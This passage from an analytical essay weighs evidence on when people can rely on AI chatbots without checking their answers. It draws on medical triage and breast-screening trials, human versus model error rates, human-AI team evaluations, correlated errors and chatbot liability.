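ChatGPT Health, a newer product, has also done badly on prewritten cases. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests accounts for some of the failures. A test's format can therefore make an AI's results look better or worse.

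### Radiologists with AI in breast screening

The best medical comparison is a Swedish trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI determined whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped them spot cancers.

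Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer. The human baseline was radiologists doing their normal work on real patients. Cancers found within two years of a clear scan counted as misses. There were 1.55 misses per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial's aim was to show that results with AI support were no worse.

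The result supports this way of working, but it doesn't show that AI is better than radiologists, because a radiologist read every scan. It also doesn't show whether the extra cancers were worth finding. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

Other studies test the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which an AI working alone found 98% as many cancers as standard reading, close enough to count as no worse. Whether an AI passes such a test depends on how many radiologists it has to match. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, the first radiologist to read each scan found 63.7% of cancers, while the normal process with two readers found 73.9%. An AI that found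 70% would do better than the first radiologist but worse than the two-reader process.

### Do models hallucinate less than people?

Testing Amodei's suggestion that models probably hallucinate less than humans first requires a definition of human hallucination. A fair equivalent would be a plausible false statement that someone sincerely presents as fact. This includes misremembered dates, repeated myths and confident wrong diagnoses, but not deliberate lies or guesses presented as guesses.

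Counting errors also requires deciding how to treat unanswered questions. In an invented test of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, a person answers 300, gets 60 of them wrong and says "I don't know" to the rest. A chatbot answers 980 and gets 98 wrong. The chatbot makes more false statements (98 against 60), but a smaller share of its answers are false (10% against 20%). Amodei would be right only on the second measure.

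No study seems to have put the same open questions to current models and a good sample of people, let both say "I don't know", and counted the confident falsehoods. The original TruthfulQA test compared models with only one person, and those models are long obsolete. Medical error rates can't replace such a study. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of American outpatients receive a wrong or missed diagnosis, while the doctors in the study by Nori and colleagues were wrong about 80% of the time. Much of that difference comes from differences between the patients. Those doctors also had to finish with a diagnosis, so many of their errors may have been answers they knew were guesses.

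Margondai and colleagues argue that human experts, unlike models, usually know the limits of their competence. That would count against Amodei's claim, but their evidence is mostly about older models' overconfidence and doesn't directly compare models with experts. Amodei's claim is plausible for people answering general-knowledge questions from memory, since models contain far more knowledge than any one person. Nobody has shown that it holds for people who can look things up or who stick to their own field.

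Even if it is true, the "more surprising" errors he mentioned could cancel the benefit. What matters to a listener is how many errors get through:

errors that get through = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that the listener accepts

In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers from GPT-5 nearly twice as often as from human advisers. If that held in daily life, a chatbot would have to make about half as many errors as a person to mislead people no more often. This is only a rough guide, because the advisers argued for answers the researchers had assigned.

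Unpredictable errors also make checking less efficient. If 80% of a colleague's mistakes are about dates, and dates make up a tenth of what the colleague tells you, you can catch most of the mistakes by checking only the dates. If a chatbot's mistakes could be anywhere, you catch only about a tenth of them by checking a tenth of its answers. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither person had any way to predict the difference.

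### Judging the person and the AI together

Some researchers think that contests between people and AI are the wrong test for tools that people will use. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They argue that benchmarks that test AI alone push companies to replace workers, and give models no credit for asking a good question or expressing uncertainty. They also cite earlier work showing that the most accurate AI doesn't always make the best teammate, because people may find it harder to predict when it will fail.

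The medical evidence supports one of their claims, that nobody can work out the team's score from the AI's score. The table uses each study's own measure, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Who did what | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming a condition (Bean and colleagues) | Better than with AI | Under 34.5% | 94.9% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 on written cases (a trial that Sánchez reviews) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
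| Doctors with GPT-5 on kidney cases (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists finding breast cancer (Gommers and colleagues) | 73.8% | 80.5% | Not tested |

People working with an AI can also outperform the AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with GPT-4o found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it. They also did better than GPT-4o alone. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who pooled such studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

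Testing teams is slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated people for early rounds and real ones before release, though they warn that simulated people probably show too little bias, fatigue and variety. Bean and colleagues found worse problems when they tried this. Their simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real users did, and had trouble with different scenarios.

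Testing an AI alone still matters when nobody will check its work. Kulveit and colleagues accept this for self-driving cars. Sánchez describes an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing the images. In a trial with 900 people, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, which met targets set in advance for the American regulator. A team score would be meaningless there, as it would for a user who accepts whatever a chatbot writes, because if that user has described the problem properly, the team is exactly as accurate as the AI.

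A solo score also helps to explain a disappointing team. In the kidney trial, doctors first gave their own answer and then saw GPT-5's. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, and the doctor switched to a right answer in only 85 of them. Without separate marks for GPT-5, the researchers couldn't have known that the other 93 were missed opportunities. (The benefit of the AI may look too large if one compares the same doctors before and after. They scored 25.4% before seeing its suggestions, well below the 37.2% of the doctors who never got any, perhaps because they knew that help was coming.)

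### Is beating people enough to skip the check?

Those 93 cases are also the best argument for trusting a system that has outperformed people. Doctors who had copied GPT-5 would have scored 77% instead of 57.5%. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. In this trial, doubting GPT-5 kept doctors from many correct answers and prevented very little harm. Many people also have no doctor to ask at night, and Nori and colleagues see particular promise for clinicians in remote or poorly equipped places. Telling people in these situations to wait for an expert may leave them with a worse source or none.

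But that argument has to compare AI with what people would actually use instead, which is sometimes better than it looks. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, that was mostly a search engine, and it helped people at least as much as a chatbot did. The kidney cases were also tidy written summaries, each with a single diagnosis, so doctors who copied GPT-5's answers might not do as well with real, messy records.

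A more basic problem is that comparing a chatbot with people helps a user decide which source to ask, but not whether to check the answer. That decision depends on the earlier rule, which weighs the harm a check is likely to prevent against its cost, regardless of how often a human would be wrong. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about 4% of drug doses and a pharmacist about 8%, a mistake would do £2,000 of harm, and reading the leaflet costs £1 of someone's time and reveals 80% of errors. Checking the chatbot's answer would prevent an expected 0.04 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £64 of harm, so the user should read the leaflet even though the chatbot is wrong less often than the pharmacist. For a question about a film, the user may not need to check the answer even if the source is worse than most people.

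With AI support, the Swedish breast screening programme outperformed the human standard. It found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but also raised about 15 false alarms. Roughly seven in ten of the women it called back didn't have cancer, so a scan alone is still not enough reason to start treatment.

The rule favours skipping the check when the only checker is worse than the AI and likely to overrule its correct answers. Human review can then lower accuracy while making people feel safer.

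Another objection is that one system's mistake can reach millions of people at once. Suppose a million people need to know the same rule. If they ask thousands of advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time, about 100,000 people get a wrong answer. If they all ask one chatbot that has a 5% chance of being wrong about this rule, the expected number is only 50,000, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that all million get a wrong answer. This risk would matter more if chatbots replaced search engines as the main way into the web, a possibility that Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examine in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*.

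Defenders of AI can reply that a company can fix a shared error for everyone at once, that human advisers who learned from the same textbook share errors too, and that chatbots don't give everybody the same answer. These replies are good for most questions, but weaker when the harm comes from many people making the same mistake together. A million voters with the wrong deadline could change an election, whereas a wrong film release date is no worse for each person when a million people believe it. Individual users can do little about this risk, so it is mainly a reason for companies to monitor answers on such subjects closely.

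Average performance is weak evidence about a single case, for surgeons as much as for chatbots, but it is the best guide for a patient who knows nothing else about the case. Human experts often give patients more evidence, since a generalist who lacks the expertise for a case can refer the patient to a specialist. A chatbot that reliably declined the questions it was likely to get wrong would deserve much the same trust.

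Unchecked reliance on AI may also weaken people's ability to check it. Sánchez reports that after a group of doctors began using AI in some colonoscopies, the share of their colonoscopies without AI that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Margondai and colleagues note that the study had only 19 doctors and that the patients before and after differed, so the result is only a warning sign. If the effect is real, AI could come to exceed the human standard partly because that standard has dropped.

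Finally, someone must answer for mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case about misleading refund advice, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected this argument, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Proof that the chatbot made fewer mistakes than the call centre might have helped Air Canada argue that it had taken reasonable care, but the chatbot's answer would still have been wrong and Moffatt would still have lost money. Other courts needn't follow the decision because it was a small-claims case.

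The tribunal held someone responsible for the chatbot's answer even though nobody had checked it. This supports the narrower conclusion that someone should be responsible for a chatbot's errors, rather than the common one that humans should check everything. A company can accept liability for a system's errors as it does for its staff's, but problems arise when nobody accepts it. Sánchez observes that a human diagnosis has an identifiable clinician behind it, while responsibility for an AI's output is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy it and users. A chatbot maker that advertises superhuman accuracy but leaves users to bear the consequences of every error is asking for more trust than it is prepared to back by accepting liability.

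### Turley's condition

Turley would drop the advice to double-check only once ChatGPT was proven to beat human experts in every domain. Statistical proof is possible in principle. Suppose there are 100 domains, and in each, experts are right 90% of the time and ChatGPT 92%. To have a 90% chance of demonstrating the lead in all 100 at the usual 5% significance level, OpenAI would need about 9,000 questions per domain. At ten minutes a question, that would take experts 150,000 hours, and the company would probably have replaced the model before they finished. A bigger lead would take far fewer questions to prove, about 560 per domain if experts scored 80% and ChatGPT 90%.

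But the number of domains isn't fixed at 100, because any domain can be divided further, into Spanish inheritance tax or the repair of one make of boiler, and an expert in each would be harder to beat. Some questions have no agreed answer to mark against, such as which of two treatments suits a patient who values comfort over a longer life. Others depend on things that a text chatbot can't observe, like the feel of a swollen abdomen. So the condition, taken literally, will never be met, and a company that adopted it could keep the same general warning for ever.

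It is also the wrong condition. It is too strict for unit conversions, since whether ChatGPT beats humans at tax law is irrelevant to them. For hard diagnoses it is too lax: MAI-DxO beat every doctor in the study and was still wrong in at least one case in seven. OpenAI could instead set a maximum error rate for each subject and remove the warning once ChatGPT meets it. The limit might be one error in 1,000 answers for unit conversions and one in 100,000 for drug doses, regardless of how well humans do.
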